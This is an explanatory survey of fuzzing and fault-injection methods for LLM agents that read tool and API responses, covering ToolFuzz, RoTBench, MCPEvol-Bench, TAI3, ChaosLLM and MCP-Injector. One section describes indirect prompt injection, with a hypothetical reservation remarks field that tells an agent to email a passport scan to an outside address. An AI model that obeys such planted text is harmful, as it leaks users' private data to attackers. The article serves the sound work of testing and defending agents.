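# Fuzzing the tool and API responses that language-model agents read

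## How fuzzing works, and why code coverage fails for agents

In fuzzing, or fuzz testing, a tester looks for software faults by repeatedly running a program on automatically altered inputs and watching for the ones that make it fail. It began in the late 1980s with random characters fed to UNIX commands and is now routine in security work. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) credits Google's OSS-Fuzz service with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects.

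In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to apply fuzzing to language-model agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses which software tools to call, reads the results and acts again until it stops. The input worth altering is often what the tools send back, such as a flight record, an error message or a web page, rather than what the user typed. Most modern fuzzers choose what to try next using code coverage, a record of which parts of a program each input caused to run. Code coverage is a poor guide for agents because the behaviour under test comes from the model and not from branches in code. Researchers have not yet settled what a fuzzer should measure instead.

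### Where outside text enters an agent

The program around the model is usually simple. In a set of experiments in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), the model receives a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's task. It responds with structured tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and arguments. The tools run, their results go back to the model, and the model either calls more tools or writes a final answer. Yagubyan capped the loop at ten rounds. Many agents reach external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client-server standard for such calls.

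Text that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote can enter this loop at five places:

- **Tool documentation.** The name, description and parameter schema of each tool are in front of the model before its first call, and are often all it has to go on.
- **Response data.** This is the ordinary content of a tool response: search results, records, prices, acknowledgements.
- **Error messages.** An error is also text that the model reads, and its wording can affect whether the agent retries, switches tools or gives up.
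- **Files.** Documents, emails, web pages and source code arrive through a tool, but third parties wrote them. So do skill files, which are packaged instructions that a user installs to extend an agent.
- **Memory.** Many agents store notes in one session and load them in the next, so a bad entry can outlast the run that created it.

A conventional program would mostly store or display such text. An agent can take any sentence of it as a reason to do something.

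### The classical loop

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was logged in to his office machine over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and the programs he was running crashed. He made the crashes the subject of a class project. Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random characters to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX and reported the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). Between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung, depending on the system.

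They counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or looped forever, and did not check whether its output was correct. In testing, the rule that decides whether a program has failed is called an oracle. This one is very crude. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) points out that a Java compiler would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin. But the oracle takes little effort to apply, and nobody has to write down what correct behaviour would be.

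Miller's method was black-box fuzzing, in which the fuzzer has no information about the inside of the program. A grey-box fuzzer adds a light record of what the program did on each input. (White-box fuzzers analyse the program's full logic; according to the same chapter, none is in common use.) The tool that made grey-box fuzzing standard was American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which Michal Zalewski released in November 2013 while at Google. It has dominated much of fuzzing research since, in the judgement of SWEN90006's *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, a set of university course notes. A special compiler first inserts a few instructions at every branch of the target program, so that each run leaves a trace. AFL then repeats five steps:

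1. Choose a seed, which is an input from the queue of those worth building on.
2. Mutate it. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) lists the usual mutation operators: flip one to four bits, add or subtract a small number, overwrite a value with a boundary case such as −1, 127 or 32,767, delete or duplicate a block of bytes.
3. Run the program on the result.
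4. If the program crashed or hung, save the input for the developers.
5. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, add the input to the queue as a new seed. Otherwise discard it.

"Branch" in step 5 means a transition between two blocks of code. Suppose one run goes through blocks A, B, C, D and E in order. A second run through A, B, C, A and E is new because C to A and A to E have not occurred before. A third run that goes through A, B and C three times before continuing to D and E takes a different route but adds no new transition, so it could enter the queue only if the fuzzer also keeps a coarse count of repetitions.

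This feedback makes a large difference. AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz* (AFL++ is the version of AFL that volunteers maintain today) reports a comparison on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of edits to files. The starting input was a dummy text file that exercised 163 transitions. Blind mutation for a comparable number of runs reached 265 transitions and produced the first four bytes of a valid edit list. AFL reached 2,597 and produced a complete edit list in four parts, without being given the format. The gap was much smaller in a second trial, where the seed was already a valid edit list and the fuzzer could make only simple sequential changes. Blind mutation reached 1,409 transitions and AFL reached 2,040. These are the developers' own figures for a single program, but they show how much a good feedback signal can help. The fuzzer keeps each input that gets a small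 step closer to being valid and starts the next mutation from there.

The alternative is to give the fuzzer the input format. *The Fuzzing Book*, an online textbook, explains that programs immediately reject most random inputs as syntactically invalid, so the code behind the input check goes untested. Mutation avoids this by making small changes to valid inputs. Grammar-based generation instead builds each input from a description of the valid structure, such as a JSON schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of each. Every input then parses, but someone has to write the description. Neither method handles rules about meaning well. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the standing weaknesses of automatic fuzzers, noting that when several messages must agree with one another, mutation mostly produces invalid inputs or tests only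 shallow behaviour.

### One reservation, altered three ways

An invented example shows what these choices mean for an agent. A user asks an agent to book a hotel in New York for the night their flight lands. The agent calls a reservation tool, which returns:

```json
{"ref": "QX7", "to": "JFK", "arrives": "2026-11-14", "seats": 1}
```

The schema requires `arrives` to be a date and `seats` to be a whole number, zero or more.

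A random byte edit can flip one bit of the record's last character, turning the closing brace into a square bracket, so that the record no longer parses. If the agent's code parses responses before passing them on, the model receives an error, and the agent can call the tool again or tell the user that the lookup failed. If the code passes on the raw text, the model can probably still read the date and book the right night. The edit is a fair test of the parser and the retry logic, but it hardly tests the model's judgement.

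If the fuzzer sets `seats` to 0, a boundary value, the record still parses and passes schema validation, but a reservation with no seats is odd. The agent might query the tool again, ask the user, or conclude that the airline has cancelled the booking and buy a new ticket.

Now suppose the tester changes `arrives` to 2026-11-15, a plausible but wrong date. The record looks normal, so the agent books a room for the wrong night. Every tool reports success, and the user discovers the mistake on arriving at the hotel. An agent could catch the error only by comparing the record with a second source, such as the airline's confirmation email. A response like this, well formed and believable but wrong, is a silent fault. Unlike the agent, the tester knows the date is false and can check whether it appears in the hotel booking.

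### Why branch coverage misleads

Suppose we applied AFL's rule for keeping inputs to these three records. The broken bracket sends the program into its error handler, which no earlier run had reached, so AFL keeps it. The wrong date takes the program through the same code as the right one, so AFL discards it. AFL keeps the zero only if the model responds by calling a tool that has not run before. Someone testing the agent would rank the three records in nearly the opposite order.

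Zhang and colleagues use Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to argue that code coverage fails for agents. The surrounding program executes the same code whether the model calls the tool that reads a file or the one that writes a file. These are completely different behaviours, but the difference arises in the neural network. Even within a single tool, reading a project's public notes and reading its stored passwords can take identical branches.

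Coverage is still useful for the harness, the code around the model that assembles prompts, parses tool calls and handles errors, because bugs there are ordinary software bugs. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that in eight of the ten agents it studied, tests reached a smaller share of lines in the harness code that depends on the model than in the project as a whole. Better coverage would help with that, but even full coverage of the harness would not measure the model's choices. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists tool selection, memory and multi-step execution among the things that statement and branch coverage miss, and finds no widely accepted standard for how much testing of an agent is enough.

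For small neural networks, researchers have counted neurons where AFL counts branches, for example by measuring what share of neurons a test suite activates. According to *RACC* (2026), which proposes a different measure for language models, these older criteria take too much computation to be practical at the scale of a language model. Someone testing an agent built on a hosted commercial model also usually cannot see the model's neurons.

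Byte-level mutation, another part of classical fuzzing, also works poorly for agents, because tool responses are partly natural language. A flipped byte in a hotel description seldom changes what the description means. Zhang and colleagues claim that an agent would reject the garbled text. That seems too strong, since language models often read past typing errors, but the mutation is of little use either way. Useful mutation operators for prose have to work on meaning, and the usual way to build one is to have another language model rewrite the text.

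Crashes are also a bad oracle when fuzzing agents. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) classifies faults in the servers that supply agents with tools. It reports that many confirmed faults produced structurally valid responses, and that a detector that waits for a crash or an explicit error would therefore miss them. Crashes are even less useful for detecting the agent's own mistakes, because an agent that has booked the wrong hotel still confirms the booking and ends its run normally.

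Then there is randomness. AFL++ has a measure for this, which it calls stability: the degree to which the program's trace stays the same when the input does. Most programs score 100%. When the figure falls too low, AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* warns, the fuzzer has difficulty telling real effects of a mutation from "phantom" ones. Agents vary by construction. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, 1,140 runs in all, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same call, so that every difference came from the model. (The models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are by now well behind the frontier, and Yagubyan used a sampling temperature of 1.0, the default at most providers.)

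Yagubyan compared two runs of a task by taking the edit distance between their lists of tool names, dividing it by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from one. For example, if one run called search, read and book and another called only search and book, they would score 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average over all pairs was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with an agreement of 0.69 on a similar scale from zero to one, and final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. So if a fuzzer treated every new list of tool calls as a discovery, part of its queue would be noise. The obvious fix is to run each input several times.

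Yagubyan also found that failure correlated with variation in the choice of tools but not with variation in arguments, and recommends the tool list as an easily computed indicator of reliability. This is encouraging for using tool lists as feedback, but the tools in that study returned correct data. In the reservation example, the harm comes entirely from one argument, the hotel date, and the tool list is identical to that of a correct run.

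Agents run far more slowly than the programs fuzzers usually test. AFL++'s documentation recommends more than 500 runs per second and warns that below 100 the job will probably take very long. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) reports that 1,350 agent runs took about 58 hours, or roughly 2.6 minutes each. A conventional fuzzer at the recommended speed would try some 77,000 inputs in the time one agent run takes. The models ran on consumer hardware, and a faster service would narrow the gap, but even if agent runs were ten times faster, the conventional fuzzer would still try several thousand inputs during each one. AFL can use mutations that almost never work because it tries so many inputs, but an agent fuzzer gets far fewer attempts, so its choice of mutations and its feedback signal matter much more.

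### Search, fault injection and hostile content

Work on altered tool responses draws on several traditions that use overlapping vocabulary and want different things.

Guided search is fuzzing in AFL's sense, because the tester uses the result of each run to choose what to try next. It is designed to find rare failures, so the share of its attempts that make an agent fail is a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

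Fault injection imposes chosen faults on a running system and measures the effect. It does not require a search. Miller and colleagues mention a related technique from network testing, in which a module in the data stream randomly destroys or alters packets to test a protocol's error recovery. For agents, the equivalent module sits between the agent and its tools. A fixed campaign of this kind can estimate how much a given mix of faults reduces performance, provided the mix resembles the faults that occur in practice.

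Security testing assumes an adversary. The typical attack is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that the agent will retrieve, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. In the reservation example, the attacker might control a free-text remarks field and use it to say that the traveller must email a passport scan to a certain address before check-in. Such tests can use guided search or a fixed list of attacks. Their oracle is often easier to write than one for ordinary faults because the attacker has a definite goal, so the tester can check whether the agent sent the email.

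We can compare these projects by what the tester changes, what signal decides whether a change is worth keeping, and what counts as a failure. AFL changes the bytes of an input file, keeps changes that trigger a new branch transition, and counts a crash or hang as a failure. A fixed fault-injection campaign has no such signal because it keeps nothing from one run to the next, so its success depends entirely on how well its designers chose the faults beforehand.

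## Testing tool documentation: ToolFuzz

Developers often write a tool's documentation as if for a colleague who can fill the gaps from experience. In March 2025, Milev, Balunović and colleagues at ETH Zurich released ToolFuzz, which searches for the gaps that make an agent fail. They call it the first automated method for testing tool documentation (*ToolFuzz*, 2025).

ToolFuzz varies the user's queries and the arguments that reach the tool. It does not alter the tool's responses or documentation. If the agent fails on a query, that is evidence that the documentation may be flawed. The queries have to resemble things people ask, which is a problem for classical fuzzers. Milev and colleagues ran AFL on an agent tool for several hours and found no failure that could realistically occur in an agent's work.

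### Kinds of documentation error

Documentation is underspecified if it omits something the model needs to know. Milev and colleagues wrote 35 tools for testing, one of which searches a mailbox by label. It accepts only six labels, including INBOX, SPAM and STARRED, but its documentation lists none of them, so a user's request for mail labeled "finance" causes an error.

Documentation is overspecified if it describes the tool's use too narrowly. Another of the 35 tools summarises text, but its description mentions only fairy tales, so a model may not use it to summarise anything else.

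Documentation is ill-specified if it disagrees with what the tool does. A clothing search in the same collection describes its colour parameter as "The email of the user who sent the email", apparently pasted from the mailbox tool. Milev and colleagues label the search as underspecified, so the boundaries between these categories are loose.

### Queries that crash a tool

ToolFuzz has separate methods for runtime errors and for wrong answers. The running example for both is a map-search tool that takes a single string. The string must begin with "query: ", which the documentation mentions, and must be shorter than 100 characters, which it does not. To find runtime errors, ToolFuzz proceeds as follows:

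1. It runs a taint analysis of the tool's code, which means that it passes in a marked value and records what the code does to it. This reveals the syntax the tool expects, such as JSON, or a string that the code will split at "query: ".
2. It generates arguments with that syntax and fills them with realistic material, such as street addresses, from dictionaries or a language model.
3. It calls the tool directly with each argument, without an agent, and keeps the arguments that raise an error. For the map tool these are the long strings.
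4. It checks each of them against the documentation by asking the agent's model to call the tool with exactly that argument. If the model refuses, ToolFuzz assumes that the documentation already rules the argument out and drops it.
5. A language model writes a natural query that would lead to the argument, and the agent runs on that query. If the tool raises an error during the run, ToolFuzz reports the query.

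ToolFuzz uses the classical oracle, a crash, but the crash must occur in the tool while an agent is using it. Most of the search happens in step 3, where each attempt takes one function call and no agent run, which makes sense because agents are slow. ToolFuzz generates arguments and filters them, but unlike AFL it has no queue of seeds, so it doesn't use successful arguments to generate new ones.

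Milev and colleagues state that this method has no false positives. This is true in that every reported error did happen, but the documentation may not have been to blame, and users might never encounter the error. For example, the query they show for the map tool is a request for places at ten invented postal addresses in a row, and another query is a request for the nearest hospital in the Andromeda Galaxy.

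### Wrong answers without an answer key

Wrong answers are harder to detect because nobody has a list of right ones for an arbitrary tool. ToolFuzz relies on a weaker requirement, which is that two users who ask for the same thing in different words should get the same result. (Software testers call this kind of requirement a metamorphic relation.) A language model reads the documentation and writes a template such as "Find [venue] in [city]". It then fills each gap with several synonyms, which gives a set of queries that should all mean the same. The agent runs on every query in the set, and ToolFuzz applies three checks:

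- **Arguments.** Did the agent call the tool with exactly the same arguments each time?
- **Outputs.** Did the tool return exactly the same output each time?
- **Plausibility.** A language model answers the queries without using the tool, and ToolFuzz takes the majority answer as its expectation. Another model call compares the agent's response with that expectation on a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

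ToolFuzz reports a set of queries only if all three checks fail.

On the map tool, one set contained requests for a grocery store near San Jose, a supermarket near "SJ USA", a food market near San Jose and a grocery market near "SJ CA". The supermarket query returned ten results and the other three returned none, because the tool's code sends a query to the index of buildings only if it contains one of a few words, including "supermarket" and "library". All other queries go to an index of natural features. The third check failed too, because the expected answer named several grocery stores and the agent had told the user that it could not find any.

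The plausibility check matters when conflicting results both look normal. Given five wordings of a question about the driving distance from Paris to Lyon, a route tool returned 939 kilometres for some and 465 for the others. The disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which figure. The model's own estimate of about 465 kilometres suggests that the error is in the 939 figure.

The best example of a documentation fault comes from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, whose PubMed tool searches the medical literature. When asked for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology, the agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper published in September 2024. PubMed has a syntax for limiting a search to a date range, but LangChain's description of the tool described the input only as a search query. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the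 description, the agent used it and retrieved a paper from November 2020. The original fault was silent from the user's point of view, because the tool ran normally and returned genuine records that didn't match the request.

Each of the checks is fairly weak. Requiring arguments to match exactly is very strict, since the arguments in Yagubyan's experiments varied even when the wording of the task did not, so some of the disagreement that ToolFuzz measures must come from the model's randomness. Live search results also change between calls. The plausibility check depends on what a model happens to know, so it is of little use for recent or private data.

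Requiring all three checks to fail removes many false alarms, but it also misses some real errors, which Milev and colleagues do not seem to acknowledge. They introduce the plausibility check partly to catch agents that are consistently wrong. But an agent that makes the same mistaken call for every wording passes the first two checks, so ToolFuzz never reports it under the combined rule, however implausible the answer.

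### What the searches found

Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain's community collection, choosing ones that need no access key, and 35 tools of their own. They used 33 of their own tools to test for runtime errors and two to test for wrong answers. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. There was no earlier method to compare with, so they built two baselines in which GPT-4o writes queries meant to make the tool fail. One baseline gives GPT-4o the tool's documentation, and the other gives it both the documentation and the source code.

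| Method | Queries (runtime errors) | Distinct errors | Queries (wrong answers) | True reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with documentation | 28,824 | 38 | 7,308 | 11 | 113 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and code | 20,440 | 42 | 9,701 | 15 | 163 |
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 41 | 2,521 | 622 | 534 |

ToolFuzz did not find more runtime errors than the baselines, but it used fewer queries to find them. It needed about 80 queries for each distinct error, against 487 for the baseline with source code and 759 for the one without. The baselines' queries caused errors slightly more often (34% and 39% of the time, against 30% for ToolFuzz), but these were mostly repeats of the same errors. The totals don't show how early each method found its errors. If the baselines found most of theirs in the first few thousand queries and then repeated themselves, the real saving is smaller.

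The methods also found different kinds of errors. ToolFuzz triggered HTTP errors in eight of the LangChain tools, while the two baselines did so in five and four. But the baselines found errors in parsing a tool's output in nine and ten tools, compared with three for ToolFuzz. A developer who wanted to find as many errors as possible would run both kinds of search.

ToolFuzz's advantage looks much larger on wrong answers. Milev and colleagues checked every report by hand and confirmed 622 from ToolFuzz, about 57 times as many as from one baseline and 41 times as many as from the other. Their headline claim, that ToolFuzz identifies 20 times more erroneous inputs than the baselines, matches neither ratio. The figure may come from adding the two baselines together, which gives 26 true reports and a ratio of 24.

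Whichever ratio is right, it counts queries, not faults. ToolFuzz generates queries in groups of synonyms, so one gap in a tool's description can account for many of the 622. Milev and colleagues did count distinct runtime errors, and by that count ToolFuzz's numerical advantage disappeared, but they give no such count for wrong answers. The comparison also changes several things at once. ToolFuzz's judge can compare the agent's reply with an expected answer, while the baselines' judge has only the question and the reply.

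About 46% of ToolFuzz's reports were false, which is tolerable for a developer reading through them. More than 90% of the baselines' reports were false.

### Repairing the documentation

If the failing queries point to faults in the documentation, they should help to fix it. Milev and colleagues gave GPT-4o a tool's original description and the failing queries, and had it write a new description of at most 100 words. They then measured how many tasks an agent on GPT-4o-mini completed with each description. The file-management benchmark has 193 tasks in 32 folder structures, and a script checks the state of the folders afterwards. The GitHub benchmark has 54 tasks in one repository.

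| Documentation | Terminal tool | File toolkit | GitHub toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5% | 22.2% | 62.6% |
| Rewritten from the description alone | 25.4% | 30.1% | 64.5% |
| Rewritten from description and code | 19.7% | 31.9% | not reported |
| Rewritten with ToolFuzz's findings | 30.4% | 33.4% | 68.8% |

The descriptions rewritten with ToolFuzz's findings performed best on all three. For the file toolkit, though, GPT-4o achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement without the findings, when given only the original description and the code and asked for a better description. The findings made more difference for the terminal tool, whose original description was a single sentence about running shell commands on a Linux machine. On the 54 GitHub tasks, the lead of about four percentage points over plain rewriting amounts to two or three tasks.

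A difference between the two rewriting prompts also confounds the comparison. The prompt that includes the findings instructs GPT-4o to mention that the agent can call the tool several times to check the state of the file system, while the prompt that uses only the description does not. This hint appears in the repaired description of the terminal tool, and it could by itself raise the score on a file-management benchmark.

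Later work on MCP servers supports the idea that better descriptions help. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers. According to a summary in MCP Playground's *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. Fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but expanding them carelessly can make results worse, according to the summary.

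### Altering the documentation itself

A more direct way to find out how much documentation matters is to change it and keep everything else fixed. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) did an early version of this in *RoTBench* by changing the names of tools and parameters. They took 105 user queries and 568 tools and made increasingly noisy versions of the toolset. The slight level puts typing errors in the names. The medium level reverses names or replaces them with random strings. The heavy level shuffles names among the tools, so that each has the wrong description, or changes the parameters, for example by adding a new required one. A final level combines a change to the tool names with a change to the parameters. The queries are fixed and have known answers, so the oracle can compare the model's choice of tool and parameters with the correct one.

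GPT-4 chose the right tool 80% of the time with clean names, 77% with typing errors, 84% with reversed or random names, 60% at the heavy level and 58% at the combined level. People scored 89% on the clean version and 86% on the combined one. These models are long obsolete. Putting plausible names on the wrong tools made GPT-4 much less accurate, but meaningless names did not, presumably because it could still use the descriptions.

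Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, varied the descriptions instead. They first used GPT-4o-mini to compare descriptions with code across 10,831 MCP servers and grouped the problems it found into 18 types. The most common were repeated tool names (7,894 cases), confusing descriptions of what a tool does (3,572) and wrong meanings for parameters (3,449). For ten servers, they then had a model write descriptions that were good or bad in one respect, without changing the code. They tested each server with 100 queries. Clearly stating what the tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate by 8.8 points and completeness by 5.9.

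The experiment replaced every tool name with a random identifier to isolate the effect of the description, so it could not measure the effect of repeated names, the most common defect in the survey. It also measured only which tool the model picked, and the model was again GPT-4o-mini.

The best evidence for recent models comes from *MCPEvol-Bench*, a July 2026 benchmark by Liu, Hu and colleagues. They studied the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. They derived 11 mutation operators from these histories, including adding a tool, changing a parameter's constraints and rewriting a description. Claude Opus 4.5 applied the operators, one per round, to the source code of real servers, with instructions to keep the old functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers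 and on the versions produced after three and five rounds, and another language model graded the results out of ten.

GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 after five rounds, a drop of 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18, a drop of 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by only about 5%. Adding tools lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points. Rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, although that operator was meant to make descriptions clearer. Several changes accumulate on each server between measurements, so these figures do not fully isolate the effect of any single operator.

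A more informative tool description can make an agent perform worse. In one case, a train ticket tool accepted either a city name or a station code, and a rewritten description added that the agent could look up station codes with another tool. When the task was to check morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, the agent with the old description used the city names and received all the trains. With the new description, it looked up the codes and asked for tickets between just one station in each city. Its score fell from ten to five, even though the new text was true and neither the tool nor the agent produced an error.

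The drop that Liu and colleagues report may be partly due to how they selected tasks. A language model wrote the tasks from the original servers, and they kept only those it rated at least 9 out of 10 for solvability on those servers, so almost any other version would be at a disadvantage. Their check on genuine older releases fits this explanation, since GPT-5.4 scored lower on the historical versions (6.63) than on the current ones (7.56). Liu and colleagues interpret their results as a failure to adapt to changing tools, which is doubtful because each run starts afresh and the agent has no old habits to unlearn.

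### Dividing requests into classes

Neither ToolFuzz nor these benchmarks can measure how much of a tool's possible use a tester has covered. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure this. Its method, since renamed TAI3, also varies what the user asks, but it tests how the agent handles the request and treats the tools as given.

The method borrows equivalence partitioning from ordinary software testing, where a tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tries one example from each. For every parameter of an API, a language model lists classes under three headings:

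- **Valid:** the request is in order, and the agent should carry it out.
- **Invalid:** the request contains a value the API cannot accept, and the agent should refuse or warn the user.
- **Underspecified:** something essential is missing, and the agent should ask.

For a parameter that takes a month as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, 0 and 13 are invalid, and "last month" is ambiguous without more context. Feng and colleagues show how agents on GPT-4o-mini misuse a smart lock's guest-access function. When a user asks for recurring weekly access for a guest, which the function does not support, the agent grants permanent access. When another user asks for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, the agent opens the door for the whole day.

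A model writes one plain request for each class. TAI3 then rewords the request to make it harder without changing its meaning, and a language model discards any version whose meaning has changed. Running the agent on every remaining version would be slow, so a small model ranks them first. It calculates the probability of each token in the user's original intent, given the new wording, and adds up the logarithms. If an intent has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is about −1.0. If a vaguer wording lowers them to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is about −3.3, and TAI3 tries that wording earlier because the agent is more likely to misread it. When a rewording causes an error in a new way, TAI3 stores a short description of the technique, such as hesitating between two options, and reuses it on parameters of the same type.

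Feng and colleagues tested 80 APIs with 233 parameters, allowing five runs of the agent per class. They measured the share of classes in which at least one run exposed an error. TAI3's largest gain was for agents on GPT-4o-mini with valid requests about finance, where it reached 61.0%, against 41.5% for a baseline in which the rewording model only reflected on its last attempt. Across all models, domains and headings, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 19.5 points, and the baseline itself found errors in 40% to 78% of the classes. Much of the method's power therefore seems to come from starting in every class, and less from how it chooses the wording.

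The classes also measure the coverage of other test suites. Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of safety tests for agents, has 60 test cases for a function that sends email. TAI3 divides that function's parameters into 35 classes, and the 60 cases fall into only four of them.

This is coverage of what users might ask. It cannot guide the search for new inputs as branch coverage does in AFL, because TAI3 writes a request for every class at the outset, so coverage is complete before the agent first runs. Each class concerns one parameter of one API, as the documentation defines it, and does not describe what a tool might return.

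## Errors, delays and corrupted output: ChaosLLM and MCP-Injector

A tester can change what a tool returns without modifying the tool or the agent by putting a small program, called a proxy, between them. The agent sends its call to the proxy as if it were the tool. The proxy usually forwards the call and returns the response, but it can also delay the response, edit it or replace it with an error. Because nothing else changes, the tester can run the same agent on the same task with and without a fault and compare the results.

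*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tried this on a small scale with agents doing simple sums and look-ups. In October 2026, Iannillo and colleagues followed it with MCP-Injector, a proxy for agents that use MCP. Both projects inject faults rather than run a guided search, but a fuzzer could use the same operators. The results also show how hard it is to tell an agent that handled a fault badly from one that had no way to succeed.

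### ChaosLLM

ChaosLLM wraps each tool of a LangChain agent in a thin layer of code that can impose five faults:

- **Unreachable.** The call fails at once with an exception.
- **Slow.** The tool gives the right answer after a long pause.
- **Hang.** The tool never answers.
- **Garbled.** The tool returns obvious nonsense of the right data type.
- **Slightly wrong.** The layer shifts a number by a random amount or, in text, makes small edits such as deleting or swapping single characters.

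The agent had five tasks: convert 150 euros to dollars at a rate of 1.1, split a restaurant bill with a tip, calculate a body mass index, estimate the driving time from Los Angeles to San Diego, and say who discovered gravity and how many years ago. Depending on the task, it could use a calculator, a search tool, Wikipedia and a clock. Iannillo ran every combination of task and fault three times on each of three OpenAI models (listed as gpt-4, gpt-4-mini and o3), for a total of 225 runs. A run counted as correct if its answer meant the same as the answer without a fault, and a person checked the labels. The time limit was 60 seconds.

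| Fault | Correct | Silently wrong | Timed out | Ended in an error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Hang | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

Garbled values did little harm. The agents seem to have recognised them as nonsense and worked out the answer themselves. But when a value was only slightly wrong, the agent gave the user a wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs, without any warning. (The prose of the paper gives 26 runs and attributes 42% of all silent errors to this fault. By the paper's own results table the share is 24 of 42, or 57%.)

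When tool output was slightly corrupted, gpt-4-mini gave a silently wrong answer in 11 of 15 runs, gpt-4 in nine and o3 in four. These counts don't support Iannillo's conclusion that all three models were equally vulnerable. But o3 may just have used its tools less, and not necessarily been better at checking them. Iannillo attributes o3's overall lead to an ability to solve such tasks unaided, and in every run that ended correctly despite a hanging tool, the agent had never called that tool.

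This limits what we can learn from the five tasks. A model that can multiply 150 by 1.1 unaided can still answer correctly when the calculator is broken, but any model would need a tool to work out a flight's arrival date. The gravity question comes closest to the flight example because its answer depends on today's date. All three models consistently timed out on this question when the clock tool hung, and the two older models assumed the year was 2023 when the clock tool was unreachable.

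One of the runs that ended in an error message was arguably a success. After receiving a garbled date, gpt-4 responded with a request that the user ask for the date and time again, which seems sensible when a tool returns corrupted output.

### The operators of MCP-Injector

ChaosLLM works only with agents built on LangChain, whereas MCP-Injector operates on the protocol itself. It acts as an MCP server to the agent and an MCP client to the real server, so it can sit between any MCP agent and its tools. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, selects an operator, applies it and writes a log entry. It can produce an error or a hang without contacting the real server, but to corrupt a response it must first fetch the genuine one.

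| Operator | What the agent receives | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Null control | The real response, unchanged | |
| Character replacement | The response with single characters changed in some words | 8% of words |
| Word substitution | The response with some words replaced by random values of the same type | 35% of words |
| Type change | The response converted to a type that violates the tool's schema, such as a whole number in place of text | |
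| Explicit error | An MCP error message in place of the result | |
| Delay | The real response, late | 30 seconds |
| Silent drop | Nothing, because the call hangs | No limit |

The null control tests whether the proxy itself changes the agent's behaviour. Iannillo and colleagues compared scores under the null control with scores without the proxy, and found no significant difference in any of 18 comparisons after correcting for multiple tests. The proxy added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each call.

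The settings were chosen by hand. The delay is 30 seconds, half the connection's time limit, so the response still arrives and the fault remains distinct from a silent drop. The word substitution rate is well below 100% because a completely garbled response would usually fail to parse, making the fault equivalent to a type change.

Neither text operator accounts for the meaning of the words. In the flight reservation from the first section, word substitution could change either the arrival date, which the agent needs to choose a hotel night, or the irrelevant booking reference. With a third of the words changed, the whole record may look suspicious. A record with a single plausible error in the field the task depends on would occur only by chance. The log also doesn't record whether the agent could have checked a wrong value against another source, a question that *SSCBench* (2026) addresses.

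Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no operators for truncated responses, missing records or schema drift. Schema drift is a change in a tool's interface, such as a renamed parameter, that makes the agent's knowledge of the tool outdated.

### Permanent, transient and intermittent faults

Reliability engineers also classify faults by how long they last. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs it. A transient fault soon clears up without intervention, and an intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts.

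The right response depends on whether the failure is temporary or permanent. If an airline's server drops one request, the agent should call again. If the airline has shut the server down, calling again is useless, and the agent should look for the date elsewhere or ask the user. The first error message may be identical in both cases, so the agent often has to retry to find out, and a good agent stops after a few attempts.

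All of ChaosLLM's faults lasted for the whole run. MCP-Injector combines six fault operators with three kinds of persistence, which gives 18 possible faults, and picks one at random when the agent makes its first tool call. A permanent fault affects every later call in the run. A transient fault affects one call. An intermittent fault stays active for a random number of calls and has some chance of affecting each one.

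### Fault frequencies from issue reports

A random draw needs probabilities. Most fault-injection studies choose them by judgement, but Iannillo and colleagues tried to derive them from faults that people had reported:

1. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers from two online registries.
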